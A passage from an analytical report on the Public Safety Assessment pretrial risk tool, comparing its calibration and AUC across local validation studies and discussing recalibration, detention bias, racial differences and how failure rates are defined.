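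This is why Kentucky's AUC did not reveal that its failure rate in band 5 was far below the developers' figure. For the same reason, an unchanged AUC after recalibration does not show whether the recalibration was worthwhile.

A medical example follows the theory closely. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* tested a model of complications after lung surgery on Chinese patients. Shifting the intercept cut every patient's predicted odds by about half, so the original predictions had been far too high. The AUC was 0.694 before the shift and 0.695 after it, a difference that must come from rounding or computation. Refitting the slope left the AUC at 0.695, and re-weighting the items raised it only to 0.703.

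### What a release matrix can correct

The PSA gives judges bands without probabilities, so its output contains no percentage that could be wrong. The error arises when people decide what each band should lead to. A county that knows its own failure rates can correct for them in the release matrix.

Suppose a county wants phone check-ins for anyone whose chance of a new arrest is above 25%. With the development rates in the table above, check-ins would start at band 4. In a place with doubled odds they would start at band 2, and in a place with halved odds at band 5. Moving the line in the matrix has the same practical effect as shifting the intercept.

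The matrix treats everyone in NCA band 6 alike, whether they have 9 points or 13, and it cannot reorder people whom the points rank wrongly. It also depends on local failure rates, which Multnomah County apparently lacked when it drew its grid. APPR's *Promoting Success* recommends expressing the scores as a likelihood of success. A county that does this with percentages needs local ones, or it will bring back the error that the bands avoid.

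*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) proposes pairing each prediction with an error rate and leaving the decision to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. This would make judges more aware of the tool's limits, but an error rate calculated from other courts' records could be as misleading as the score itself.

### Predictive shrinkage

Criminologists call the loss of accuracy when an agency adopts a tool built elsewhere "predictive shrinkage." They usually measure it by the AUC, which reflects only how well a tool ranks people, so a tool can show no shrinkage and still give the wrong failure rate for every risk band. *Never Going to Let You Down* (Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from tools for people on probation, on parole or in prison. The Level of Service tools, which began with a sample of 112 halfway-house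 residents in Canada, had an AUC of 0.77 in the original sample, 0.69 elsewhere in Canada and 0.61 in the United States. An Ohio tool's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.59 in Indiana and to 0.66 in Texas, where officials had adapted its questions.

Some of this loss comes from overfitting, not geography. A tool fitted to a small sample picks up chance patterns, so its AUC will fall with any new group, even in the same town. Overfitting should matter less for the PSA, since its developers used 746,525 cases.

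Hamilton's group had a better test in Tennessee, which adopted a tool from Washington State. The table shows the average AUC across four kinds of reoffending.

| Version of the tool | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Washington weights, tested in Washington | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Washington weights, tested in Tennessee | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Weights from Washington people matched to Tennessee's, tested in Tennessee | 0.71 | 0.68 |
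| Weights from Tennessee data, tested in Tennessee | 0.75 | 0.74 |

In the third row, matching corrected for the mix of people as far as the records allowed, but it recovered less than half of the loss. The rest presumably came from different links between factors and outcomes, different records, or both. The researchers also recoded some answers for the final version, so local data may not explain all of the improvement. They helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in the result. Still, the experiment shows that re-weighting can restore a ranking damaged by a move to a new place.

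Ursino, Hamilton and Kigirl extend the argument to the PSA in *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*. They compared the PSA and two other widely used pretrial tools with one that Hamilton's group had built for King County, Washington. The local tool separated low-risk from high-risk defendants more sharply, with a gap of 14 percentage points for new arrests at the top of the scale. But it also used information on employment, education and social support, and it scored men and women separately. Its developers also used the same 28,147 cases to test the tool and to update it. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the advantage came from local fitting.

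### The case against local fitting

Pooled data give steadier estimates than data from a small county, which has few failures. For a failure rate *p* among *n* released people, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table shows the standard error for an outcome with a true rate of 5%.

| Released people | Expected failures | Standard error | Range that covers about 95% of samples |
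|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 0.97 points | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.49 points | 4.0% to 6.0% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.15 points | 4.7% to 5.3% |

These figures are for a single county-wide rate. If the 500 people were divided evenly among six bands, each band would have about 83 people and four failures, and the standard error of each band's rate would be 2.4 percentage points. The observed rates of two bands could easily fall in the wrong order by chance. Re-weighting nine factors would spread the same 25 failures even more thinly.

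Binuya and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 people who had the outcome and 100 who did not. At Kentucky's rates, a county would need about 700 released people to study missed hearings but about 9,100 to study new violent arrests. Policy Research Associates (2025) had 4,570 usable cases from three and a half years in Pennington County, South Dakota, counting only closed cases in which the court had released the person on recognizance. At Kentucky's rates, that many cases would include about 680 missed hearings and 50 new violent arrests.

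Poor records can also shrink a sample. The Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* used felony cases from only two judicial districts because only those had sufficiently reliable court and jail data.

A county should prefer its own estimate of a failure rate when the chance error in that estimate is smaller than the error in the borrowed rate. For a 5% outcome, if the borrowed rate is off by one percentage point, the two errors are equal when the county has data on about 475 released people. If it is off by two points, they are equal at about 120 people. For Kentucky's band 5, the borrowed rate was off by 28 points. Small samples are therefore a weak argument against measuring local failure rates, at least for common outcomes.

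They are a much better argument against re-weighting. In the lung-surgery study, open-chest surgery raised the predicted risk in the original model, but after re-weighting it lowered the risk by almost twice as much. This reversal could reflect a real feature of the Chinese hospitals, or it could be noise. Building a new model in every place also duplicates work. Binuya and colleagues count about 60 models for breast cancer, most of which use the same predictors.

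A county can also blend its own estimate with the pooled one, giving its own more weight as its records grow. Suppose county rates typically differ from the pooled rate by two percentage points and the local standard error is one point. The local estimate then gets a weight of 2² / (2² + 1²), or 80%. If the county measured 7% and the pooled rate is 5%, the blended estimate is 6.6%.

### Zombie predictions

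Places also change over time. *Danger Ahead* (2018), a law review article by John Logan Koepke and David Robinson, makes a well-known criticism of pretrial tools on this basis. Many jurisdictions that adopt a risk tool also reform bail by sending text reminders of court dates, helping people get to court, and offering supervision in place of money bail. These measures should reduce failures, so a tool fitted to records from before the reforms will overstate the risk. Koepke and Robinson call its outputs "zombie predictions" because the risk they describe no longer exists.

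Reminders that reduce missed hearings lower the base rate. If they cut missed hearings by a quarter, a score that used to mean a 20% risk now means 15%, and a judge who still assumes 20% will be too cautious. Shifting the intercept would fix this. If reminders mainly help people who have forgotten hearings before, a past missed hearing will also become a weaker sign of future ones, and only re-weighting would correct that.

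The mechanism is plausible, and the PSA's development data, which end in 2011, are old enough for it to matter. But reform also changes who is released. Suppose a court used to release 60 of every 100 people in some score band, and 20% of them missed court. The other 40 stayed in jail, and 35% of them would have missed court if released. After the reform, the court releases all 100 and sends reminders that cut everyone's risk by a quarter. The rates fall to 15% and about 26%, so the average for the band is 19.5%. The old figure of 20% is still almost exactly right, even though the reminders worked. If the newly released group included a few more high-risk people, the tool would understate the risk.

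The available comparisons are a poor test of the prediction that old tools overstate risk. Kentucky's low rate in band 5 fits the prediction, but the 48% it falls short of comes from a mixture of nine sources, and differences between Kentucky and that mixture could explain the gap without any reform. The developers' second set of 500,000 cases would not settle the question either, because it came from what APPR calls a "different mix of jurisdictions", so the place changed as well as the time.

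Bernalillo County's figures date from after its 2017 reforms, which introduced the PSA and let prosecutors ask judges to detain people without bail. Failure rates still rose with the severity of the recommendation, from 8.5% to 28.1% for missed hearings, so the ranking still held under the new system. Ferguson's team gave no failure rates by score for the years before the reforms, so its figures cannot show whether the same score had come to mean a lower risk.

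A proper test would stay in one county and keep the same definitions. Researchers would retroactively apply the PSA to cases from before the reform, then compare failure rates within each score band before and after it, allowing for changes in who was released. Such a test is possible in principle in Bernalillo County, where the court supplied case records back to January 2014, more than three years before it started using the tool.

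## Local validation studies: does the ranking hold in new places?

Most local studies of the PSA test whether, among the people a court released, those with higher scores failed more often. This is a simpler question than whether a score's meaning has changed over time. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, count at least a dozen such studies.

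### From a jail log to an AUC

RTI International, a research institute, tested the PSA on old records from Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, while the county was still deciding whether to use the tool. DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023), in *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Fulton County, Georgia*, started with 51,867 jail admissions from 2017 and 2018. They removed 10,517 that did not follow an adult's new arrest, such as admissions for probation violations, and 7,446 without usable court records. They also removed 13,695 admissions of people who stayed in jail until their cases ended, which left 20,209.

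No judge in the county saw a PSA score in those years. The team calculated the scores afterwards from jail, court and criminal-history records. By the end of 2019, 3,305 people had missed a hearing and 4,946 had been arrested again.

The published AUC of 0.65 for new arrests can be calculated by pairing each of the 4,946 people who had a new arrest with each of the 15,263 who did not, about 75 million pairs. The person with the new arrest was in the higher NCA band in 55% of pairs and the lower band in 25%, and the two were in the same band in the other 20%. Adding half of the ties to the 55% gives 0.65.

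The bands rank people by risk, but only loosely. Because most released people score low, 41% of those with a new arrest came from bands 1 and 2, and only 16% from bands 5 and 6.

Other studies have used the scores that court staff gave at the time, including *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) and the validations in Pennington and Multnomah counties. These scores include any mistakes staff made, which is useful to know about, but judges had also seen the scores and may have acted on them.

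The studies also differ in what they count. Lovins and Magnuson kept only each person's first assessment in a closed case, which cut 34,920 Multnomah assessments to 7,077. Greiner's group kept every case in which the person was released for at least a day, so the same person can be counted more than once. Its 6,345 cases involve 4,707 people.

### Fourteen places

The table gives AUCs where available and ratings elsewhere. Zottola's group rates an AUC of 0.55 to 0.63 as "fair", 0.64 to 0.70 as "good", and 0.71 or above as "excellent". Names in parentheses are funders or clients, where known. The Access to Justice Lab is Greiner's group at Harvard Law School. Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the PSA's two developers, co-wrote the Lucas County study. The first three places are in states whose courts supplied records for the tool's development.

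| Place | Years | Cases | Researchers | FTA | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2013–14 | 164,597 | RTI | good | 0.650 |
| Lucas County, Ohio | 2012–18 | – | Lowenkamp and others | fair | good |
| Volusia County, Florida | – | – | – | fair | good |
| Harris County, Texas | 2017–19 | over 60,000 | Access to Justice Lab | fair | good |
| Kane County, Illinois | 2016–19 | over 13,000 | Access to Justice Lab | good | fair |
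| McLean County, Illinois | 2016–20 | 6,345 | Access to Justice Lab | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| San Francisco | – | – | – | fair | fair |
| Los Angeles County | – | – | – | excellent | excellent |
| Fulton County, Georgia | 2017–18 | 20,209 | RTI (Arnold Ventures) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pierce County, Washington | 2017–18 | 4,111 | RTI (Arnold Ventures) | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Thurston County, Washington | 2017–18 | 3,066 | RTI (Arnold Ventures) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
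| Pennington County, South Dakota | 2018–21 | 4,570 | Policy Research Associates (MacArthur Foundation) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| New Mexico, two districts | 2019–24 | 10,872 | University of New Mexico (state courts) | moderate to good | similar |
| Multnomah County, Oregon | 2023–25 | 7,077 | JSP | 0.633 | 0.658 |

The ratings are less reliable than the numbers. For Harris County, Zottola and colleagues rate FTA good and NCA fair, while APPR rates FTA fair and NCA good, as in the table. APPR's summary of the Thurston study mistakenly gives Pierce's sample size. Severson and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.67 to 0.70 for Kentucky, but the AUC for new arrests there was 0.650. Lowenkamp's team could not reproduce an earlier analysis of Lucas County.

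Of the 13 AUCs in the table, 11 lie between 0.61 and 0.70. The exceptions are the AUCs for missed hearings in Pierce and Pennington counties, at 0.56 and 0.55. The PSA therefore ranks people better than chance almost everywhere, but it doesn't rank them very well in any of the results reported as numbers. Lovins and Magnuson note that most criminal justice tools score between 0.60 and 0.70, so the PSA is typical.

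AUCs vary less across studies for new arrests (NCA) than for missed hearings (FTA). They range from 0.61 to 0.68 for NCA, a spread of 0.07, compared with a spread of 0.15 for FTA. A plausible reason is that missed hearings depend more on local practice, such as how many hearings a court schedules.

If the PSA lost much accuracy outside the states that helped to build it, the local studies should show a gap, but they show no clear one. For missed hearings, one of the three studies from those states reaches "good", compared with four of the ten others that have a number or a comparable rating. For new arrests, all three do, compared with six of the ten, but three out of three would happen about one time in five even if each study had only a six-in-ten chance of reaching "good". The best results come from Los Angeles, McLean and Thurston, none of which is in a state whose own courts supplied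 records.

Arnold Ventures helped create the tool and paid for several of the tests, which is a reason for some caution. But the Pierce result, one of the weakest, came from a study it supported.

### Two counties in Washington, and felony cases

The same team studied Pierce and Thurston counties for the same years, using the same state criminal-history records, which makes the two counties useful to compare. *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Thurston County, Washington* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023) reported an AUC of 0.67 for missed hearings, while *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Pierce County, Washington* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023) reported 0.56. With samples of this size, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.01, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

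The Thurston sample included cases from every level of court, while the Pierce sample had only felonies. People in Pierce County also told the researchers that defendants in those years had to attend many hearings, which gave everyone more chances to miss one. The county later reduced the number of hearings. If having many hearings causes careful and careless people alike to miss some, a score based on past behavior will separate the two groups less well. In Pierce County, the rate of missed hearings hardly changed between bands 2 and 5.

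Multnomah County's figures also suggest that felony cases are harder to rank:

| Multnomah cases | FTA | NCA |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanors | 0.631 | 0.634 |
| Felonies | 0.587 | 0.592 |
| All | 0.633 | 0.658 |

The AUC for all cases is higher than for felonies or misdemeanors alone. The full sample also contains pairs of one felony defendant and one misdemeanor defendant, and the tool must have ranked those pairs better than pairs within either group. Part of its performance therefore comes from distinguishing felony defendants from misdemeanor defendants, which doesn't help a court that scores only felonies.

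Lovins and Magnuson suggest that because felony cases last longer and involve more hearings, time on release drives failure regardless of the score, but they could not confirm this. The weakness is not universal. Severson and colleagues report 0.64 for both outcomes in Bernalillo County's felony cases.

### Race and sex

Researchers test for differences between groups in two ways. They can compute the AUC for each group and compare the figures, which shows whether the score ranks people equally well within each. Or they can fit a regression such as this one:

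logit *p* = α + β × score + γ × group + δ × (group × score)

Here "group" is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. If γ and δ are both zero, the same score means the same risk for both groups. If δ is not zero, risk rises with the score faster in one group than in the other. Criminologists call this differential prediction.

The worst result on either test comes from Pennington County. The AUC for missed hearings was 0.64 among white people and 0.48 among Native American people, who made up 63% of the cases. Because 0.48 is below 0.5, the ranking ran slightly backwards for Native American people, and those in the lowest band missed court more often than those in the highest. Zottola and colleagues advised the county to stop using FTA scores to set release conditions, but thought the scores could still help it decide whom to offer voluntary support.

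The way the county kept records may explain some of this. Staff could record only the first failure in a case, either a missed hearing or a new arrest. Suppose 30 of 100 people in band 1 and 60 of 100 in band 6 would miss a hearing if they weren't arrested first. If police arrest 3 of the 30 and 30 of the 60 before they miss one, the records will show 27 missed hearings in band 1 and 30 in band 6, which hides most of the difference in risk. But the same recording rule applied to white people, and the ranking held up for them.

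The same rule raises doubts about another statement in the study. Staff recorded 1,700 missed hearings and 1,697 new arrests. Since no case could have both, about three-quarters of the 4,570 cases had one or the other. Yet the summary says that about two-thirds of people had neither.

DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) found in *Public safety assessment: Predictive utility and differential prediction by race in Kentucky* that the link between the FTA score and missed hearings differed by race. They judged that this did not lead to disparate impact, meaning an unequal burden on one racial group. According to APPR, the tool gave Black people lower scores than white people who missed court at the same rate. In Lucas County, Black people missed court more often than white people at the low end of the FTA scale and less often at the top.

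In the Fulton study, DeMichele and colleagues conclude that the NCA scale "overpredicts" new arrests for white people. This is confusing because their regression gives white people in band 5 about a 50% chance of a new arrest and people of color about 45%. A judge who assumes band 5 means the same risk for everyone would underestimate the risk for white people. The estimate is shaky because only 50 white people in the top two bands had a new arrest.

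Women in Fulton's NCA bands 1 to 3 had new arrests at rates of 11%, 17% and 25%, compared with 15%, 22% and 31% for men in the same bands.

Differences in AUC between racial groups have no consistent direction. In McLean County, AUC was significantly higher for white people than for Black people on both scales. In Thurston County, it was higher for people of color than for white people on new arrests (0.71 against 0.66) but lower on missed hearings (0.65 against 0.68). In Multnomah County, it was highest for Hispanic people and lowest for Black people on both scales. AUCs for men and women differed by at most 0.04 in Pierce, Thurston, Pennington and Multnomah counties, and were usually higher for men.

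Whether researchers report such a difference depends partly on the p-value threshold they choose. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were really alike. DeMichele and colleagues, citing the large sample, required a p-value below 0.001 in Pierce County, so they reported no difference by race in the FTA results, where the p-value was 0.035. Zottola's group called a difference with a p-value of 0.022 significant. In their tally of earlier work, five of eight studies show differential prediction by race for missed hearings, and three of eight for new arrests. One of the five is the Fulton County study, in which the RTI team had treated the same result, with a p-value of 0.017, as no difference.

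A strict significance threshold suits a sample of 164,597, but with 4,111 people it can miss differences that matter. A finding of "no significant difference" in the smaller sample is therefore weak evidence that the tool treats groups alike.

Some groups do not appear in the tests. Lovins and Magnuson left out 145 Native American and Alaska Native people because there were too few to analyze, so their Multnomah study cannot show whether Pennington's problem exists in Oregon. In New Mexico, race was missing from 64.6% of the records, so Severson and colleagues could not test for racial differences.

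### People who never left jail

All these AUCs cover only people who were out of jail for at least part of their case. The share of eligible people who stayed in jail throughout was 40% in Fulton County, 36% in Pierce, 32% in Thurston and about 19% in McLean.

Greiner and colleagues explain how pretrial detention can make a good tool look bad in a validation study. If judges detain the riskiest people with high scores, the high scorers left in the data are the safer ones, and the gap in outcomes between high and low scorers shrinks.

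Suppose a score has two levels, with 100 people at each. If released, 40 people at the high level and 15 at the low level would fail. The AUC for all 200 people is a respectable 0.66. Now suppose the judge, who knows things the score leaves out, detains 50 of the high scorers, including 30 of the 40 who would fail. The judge also detains 10 low scorers, including one who would fail. Researchers then see 10 failures among 50 high scorers and 14 among 90 low scorers, and calculate an AUC of 0.54, which makes the same tool look nearly useless.

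Judges can detain people who would score higher without using the PSA, because they can read a criminal record. In each of RTI's three counties, none of which had yet adopted the tool, detained people had higher average scores than released people. Thurston had the smallest gap and the highest AUCs on both scales. Three counties are only slight evidence, but the pattern is consistent with detention making the tool look less accurate than it is.

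The bias can also make the tool look better than it is, if judges detained high scorers who would have done well. Once a court uses the scores, supervising high scorers with frequent check-ins should prevent some of the failures the tool predicted, which lowers the AUC.

Greiner's group knew of no established way to avoid studying only released people. The group also points out that no validation study can show whether a county is better off with the tool than without it.

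### Missing arrests and borrowed labels

Records of new arrests often leave out arrests made in other jurisdictions. Greiner's group asked the Illinois State Police for statewide data in May 2020 and had no approval by October, so the McLean study covers only arrests in the county's own records. The Kane study had the same gap. Lovins and Magnuson counted a new arrest when it led to a jail booking in the Multnomah County sheriff's data. The county includes Portland, which is across a river from Washington State, so the data could easily miss arrests made in Washington.

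Arrests missing from the records lower the measured AUC only slightly if they are missing at random. Suppose 20% of released people have a new arrest, the true AUC is 0.68, and the records miss a quarter of the arrests. Of every 100 people, 85 then have no recorded arrest, and 5 of those 85 were in fact arrested. The score does no better than chance at ranking those 5 against people with a recorded arrest, so the measured AUC is (80/85) × 0.68 + (5/85) × 0.5, or about 0.67. The measured arrest rate falls from 20% to 15%, which is a much bigger error. Missing arrests would seriously distort the ranking only if they were more common at some scores than at others, for example if people with long records moved around more.

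Definitions of a missed hearing also vary. The McLean and Multnomah studies counted a missed hearing only if it led to a warrant, as the official definition does, but Pennington County counted a failure to appear on any scheduled court date.

The labels "fair" and "good" are borrowed from conventions for Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers commonly call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC equals Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three values of *d* then become AUCs of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71, almost exactly the boundaries of the rating scale. These boundaries are not based on how accurate a score should be for a decision about someone's liberty.

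Researchers also apply the labels differently. Multnomah's 0.658 for new arrests would be "good" on Zottola's scale, but it is "moderate" in the guide that Lovins and Magnuson print and "acceptable" in their own text. Zottola's group calls Pennington's 0.55 for missed hearings "poor", although "fair" starts at 0.55 on its scale. Rounding probably explains the mismatch.

### The points were the same every time

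None of the studies in the table tests a changed version of the tool, so neither a high nor a low AUC shows whether locally set points would help.

In McLean County, all of the PSA's factors were related to the outcomes in the expected direction. But whether a person had missed a hearing in the past two years correlated more strongly with missing court than the full FTA score did. The other items, at their official weights, seem to have weakened the score. Testing whether different weights would have ranked McLean's defendants better would require estimating those weights on some of the county's cases and checking them on the rest.

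## Does the same score mean the same failure rate everywhere?

In most local studies, people with higher scores fail more often, but the failure rate within a given band varies widely between jurisdictions. In New Jersey, 53% of defendants in NCA band 6 faced a new charge while on release, according to New Jersey Courts' *Report to the Governor and the Legislature*, which covers people charged in 2018. The comparable figure was 32.4% in Multnomah County and 40.4% in two New Mexico judicial districts. In San Francisco, Skog and Lacoe, in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, found new arrests in 74% of band 6 cases. They also found new arrests in 33% of band 1 cases, slightly more than in Multnomah's band 6.

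### Band by band

The tables below show the share of cases in each band with a new arrest or a missed hearing. San Francisco appears twice because Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the PSA's developers, scored 15,876 of its old cases before the city adopted the tool.

| NCA band | Developers' figures | Multnomah 2023–25 | New Mexico 2019–24 | San Francisco 2010–13 | San Francisco 2016–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
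| 1 | 10% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 7% | 33% |
| 2 | 15% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 14% | 49% |
| 3 | 23% | 19.1% | 20.3% | 21% | 55% |
| 4 | 30% | 25.9% | 28.1% | 27% | 62% |
| 5 | 48% | 30.1% | 34.0% | 31% | 68% |
| 6 | 55% | 32.4% | 40.4% | 37% | 74% |

| FTA band | Developers' figures | Multnomah 2023–25 | New Mexico 2019–24 | San Francisco 2010–13 | San Francisco 2016–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 16% | 34% |
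| 2 | 15% | 25.5% | 16.8% | 27% | 44% |
| 3 | 20% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 34% | 51% |
| 4 | 31% | 35.3% | 36.7% | 39% | 60% |
| 5 | 35% | 43.6% | 50.0% | 44% | 69% |
| 6 | 40% | 43.2% | 51.5% | 40% | 66% |

The developers' figures for new arrests are within about four points of the rates in Multnomah, New Mexico and the older San Francisco cases in bands 1 to 4. In bands 5 and 6, which bring the strictest recommendations, they are 14 to 23 points too high. Kentucky's rate in band 5 was lower still, at 19.7%. New Jersey's rates, however, were close to the developers' figures at both ends of the scale, with 9% in band 1 and 53% in band 6.

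The developers' figures for missed hearings are mostly too low. Most local rates in the table are well above them, and none is below. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, most defendants at every risk level appeared in court, according to the UNC School of Government's *What Risk Assessment Validation Tells Us About Pretrial Failures*. In San Francisco from 2016 to 2019, that was true only of bands 1 and 2.

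Skog and Lacoe print the developers' twelve percentages and attribute them to the developers' 500,000 test cases, not the cases used to fit the tool. Elsewhere, though, they describe the sample as the one used to create the tool. If the figures do come from the test cases, that would explain why low-risk federal defendants did not pull the rates down.

### What each study counted

New Jersey's 53% and Multnomah's 32.4% measure different things. New Jersey counted any new charge for an indictable crime or a "disorderly persons" (minor) offense. It scored everyone charged, including the 68% who received a summons and never went to jail, and followed them until their cases ended or October 31, 2019. Multnomah counted only county jail bookings and left out open cases, which both make a low rate more likely.

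Counting only new felony charges would cut Bernalillo County's rate by about a third. If the difference in counting rules between New Jersey and Multnomah had a similar effect, New Jersey's 53% would fall to roughly 35%, close to Multnomah's figure. The gap between their rates is therefore weak evidence that defendants in the two places behave differently.

In Harris County, Texas, the rate of missed hearings for the same group of people depended on the definition. Greiner's team found a missed hearing in 19% of cases when they counted only warrants that came with a forfeited bond, and in 27% when they dropped the bond requirement.

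New Jersey reports that defendants made 89.9% of their court appearances. This is the state's best-known court figure, but it cannot go in the FTA table because it measures the share of hearings attended, not the share of people who missed any. Someone with a 10% chance of missing each of five hearings has a 41% chance of missing at least one. The actual share of defendants who missed a hearing would be lower than 41%, since some people miss repeatedly and others never do, but it would still be well above 10%.

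The New Mexico figures may understate failure rates. Severson and colleagues say they excluded people who stayed in custody throughout their cases, yet they list only 83.4% of the sample as released before trial. If the rest were in jail the whole time, they could not fail, and the rates among people who were released would be about 29% instead of 24% for missed hearings and 24% instead of 20% for new arrests.

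San Francisco's rise is the hardest to explain. Between the two periods, the rate of missed hearings went from 16% to 34% in band 1 and from 40% to 66% in band 6. Skog and Lacoe suggest that the scores may be part of the reason, because the earlier study used only local records and so scored some people too low. But using complete records should have lowered the rate in the low bands. In the earlier study, a man with several missed hearings in Oakland would have landed in a low band and raised its failure rate, whereas complete records would move him to a higher band.

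One explanation for the rise in new arrests is that the earlier study counted only arrests in San Francisco, while the later one counted arrests anywhere in California. That cannot explain the rise in missed hearings, since both studies counted hearings missed in the city's own courts. The city may have released riskier people after 2016, and Skog and Lacoe note that it detains few defendants compared with many places. The later study also left out people released within hours, because staff did not score them, while the earlier one may have included them.

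Court practice can also change the rate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when San Francisco held hearings virtually, the appearance rate among clients of its pretrial agency rose from 69% to 76%. Judges may also have excused absences or withheld warrants more often in those months, so it is unclear whether people became more reliable.

### Overall rates

Overall failure rates are available for more places than failure rates by score band. But a county can have a high overall rate simply because it releases many people with high scores.

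| Place | Missed hearing | New arrest | What affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 14.8% | 10.6% | Statewide arrest data |
| Fulton County, Georgia | 16% | 24% | Tool not yet in use |
| McLean County, Illinois | 18.1% | 15.5% | County arrests only |
| Harris County, Texas | 19% or 27% | 17% | County arrests only |
| Lucas County, Ohio | 24% | 15% | Regional data; after adoption |
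| Thurston County, Washington | 24.5% | 16.5% | All levels of court |
| Pierce County, Washington | 32.5% | 29.3% | Felonies only |
| San Francisco | 49% | 55% | Statewide arrest data |
| Los Angeles County | 54% | 49% | Statewide arrest data |

Arrests missing from county-only data probably contribute to the gap between the California counties and places like McLean. They can't be the main reason, though, because Kentucky also had statewide data and reported the lowest rate.

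Pierce and Thurston counties make a better comparison because one team studied both in the same way. New arrests were almost twice as common in Pierce, but its sample contained only felony cases, so the comparison is poor evidence about whether people there are more likely to reoffend. It is still good evidence that a Washington court should not use a neighboring county's rates.

Fulton had fewer missed hearings than Thurston but more new arrests, so a county that wanted to correct for its local rates would have to adjust each scale separately.

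Failure rates also rise faster with score in some counties than in others. APPR reports that each additional point on the FTA scale is associated with an increase of 22% in Pierce, 34% in Fulton and 48% in Thurston. These are increases in odds, although APPR's summaries describe some of them as increases in probability. In McLean, Greiner and colleagues found a 71% increase in the odds. From band 1 to band 6, the odds of missing court rise less than threefold in Pierce and almost fifteenfold in McLean. A county like Pierce would need to refit the slope as well as the intercept.

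### Two districts in one court system

New Mexico's First and Thirteenth Judicial Districts allow a closer comparison, because they belong to the same state court system and Severson and colleagues studied them together. Nearly all the First District's cases came from the magistrate court in Santa Fe. The Thirteenth District covers Sandoval, Valencia and Cibola counties, west and south of Santa Fe.

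In the First District, 65.0% of defendants made their court appearances and 75.9% had no new criminal activity, compared with 78.9% and 82.0% in the Thirteenth. The tool ranked people about equally well in both districts, with AUCs for missed hearings of 0.704 and 0.700.

Part of the gap exists because people in the First District had higher scores. The average FTA band among everyone scored was 3.15 there and 2.66 in the Thirteenth. In the two districts combined, the appearance rate falls by about eight points per band, so the half-band difference accounts for roughly four of the 13.9 points. For new arrests, the same calculation explains about two of the 6.1 points. By this estimate, most of the difference remains among people with similar scores. Severson and colleagues did not publish rates by band for each district, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

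Record-keeping probably doesn't explain the gap in missed hearings, because the state's database matched the researchers' manual case lookups 99% of the time. For new criminal activity, the match rate was 92.7% and varied by district. The six-point gap in new arrests is less certain because it is small enough for errors on that scale to matter.

The districts may also differ in how long cases last, what charges people face, how closely officials supervise them, and what share were never released from jail. Severson and colleagues caution that the district rates do not adjust for these differences. Court practices may matter even within one county. In Valencia County, 81.7% of defendants appeared at the magistrate court in Los Lunas and 76.0% at the one in Belen, yet the Belen defendants had slightly fewer new charges. A difference in how the two courts handle absences would fit that pattern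 better than a difference in the defendants.

Whatever the cause, a Santa Fe judge who used the pooled table above would underestimate how often people in most bands miss court, and a Los Lunas judge would overestimate it.

### Uneven steps

The bands are numbered 1 to 6, which suggests that each step adds about the same risk. Greiner and colleagues tested this in McLean County. New arrests rose from 4% in band 1 to 30% in band 6, by about five points at each step. Missed hearings rose from 9.1% to 51.8%, but the steps ranged from 3.2 to 12.9 points, with small increases at the bottom and larger ones between bands 3 and 5. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 5 to 6 were not statistically significant.

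According to APPR's summary, the same team found a different pattern in Kane County. Differences between adjacent FTA bands were again smaller at the low end, but differences between adjacent NCA bands shrank toward the top, and those between bands 4 and 5 and between bands 5 and 6 were not significant.

The top two FTA bands have similar failure rates almost everywhere. The rates were 43.6% and 43.2% in Multnomah, 50.0% and 51.5% in New Mexico, and 69% and 66% in San Francisco. Small samples explain some of this. Lovins and Magnuson report 339 people in Multnomah's FTA band 6, but their breakdown by sex adds up to only 248, which gives a standard error of about three points. Still, the rates in these three places don't suggest that a person with 7 FTA points is much more likely to miss court than one with 5 or 6.

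Effective supervision could also narrow the gap in failure rates between the highest scores. Under Multnomah's matrix, everyone in FTA band 6 is supposed to phone in weekly, while some people in band 5 phone only once a month. The validation study was designed to test the tool and not the monitoring, so it cannot show whether the calls had this effect.

For new arrests, the largest step in the developers' figures is from band 4 to band 5, where the rate rises 18 percentage points, from 30% to 48%. The same step is much smaller in every local table. It was 4.2 points in Multnomah, 5.9 in New Mexico and 6 in San Francisco's recent cases. In Multnomah, the estimated risk of the 22-year-old who drops from band 5 to band 4 on his twenty-third birthday would fall from about 30% to 26%.

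Multnomah's matrix handles the steps quite differently from the way the local rates do. This is what happens to someone in FTA band 3 as the NCA band rises:

| Change in NCA band | Rise in new arrests | Change in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 3.4 points | None |
| 3 to 4 | 6.8 points | No monitoring to monthly calls |
| 4 to 5 | 4.2 points | Monthly to every other week |
| 5 to 6 | 2.3 points | Every other week to weekly |

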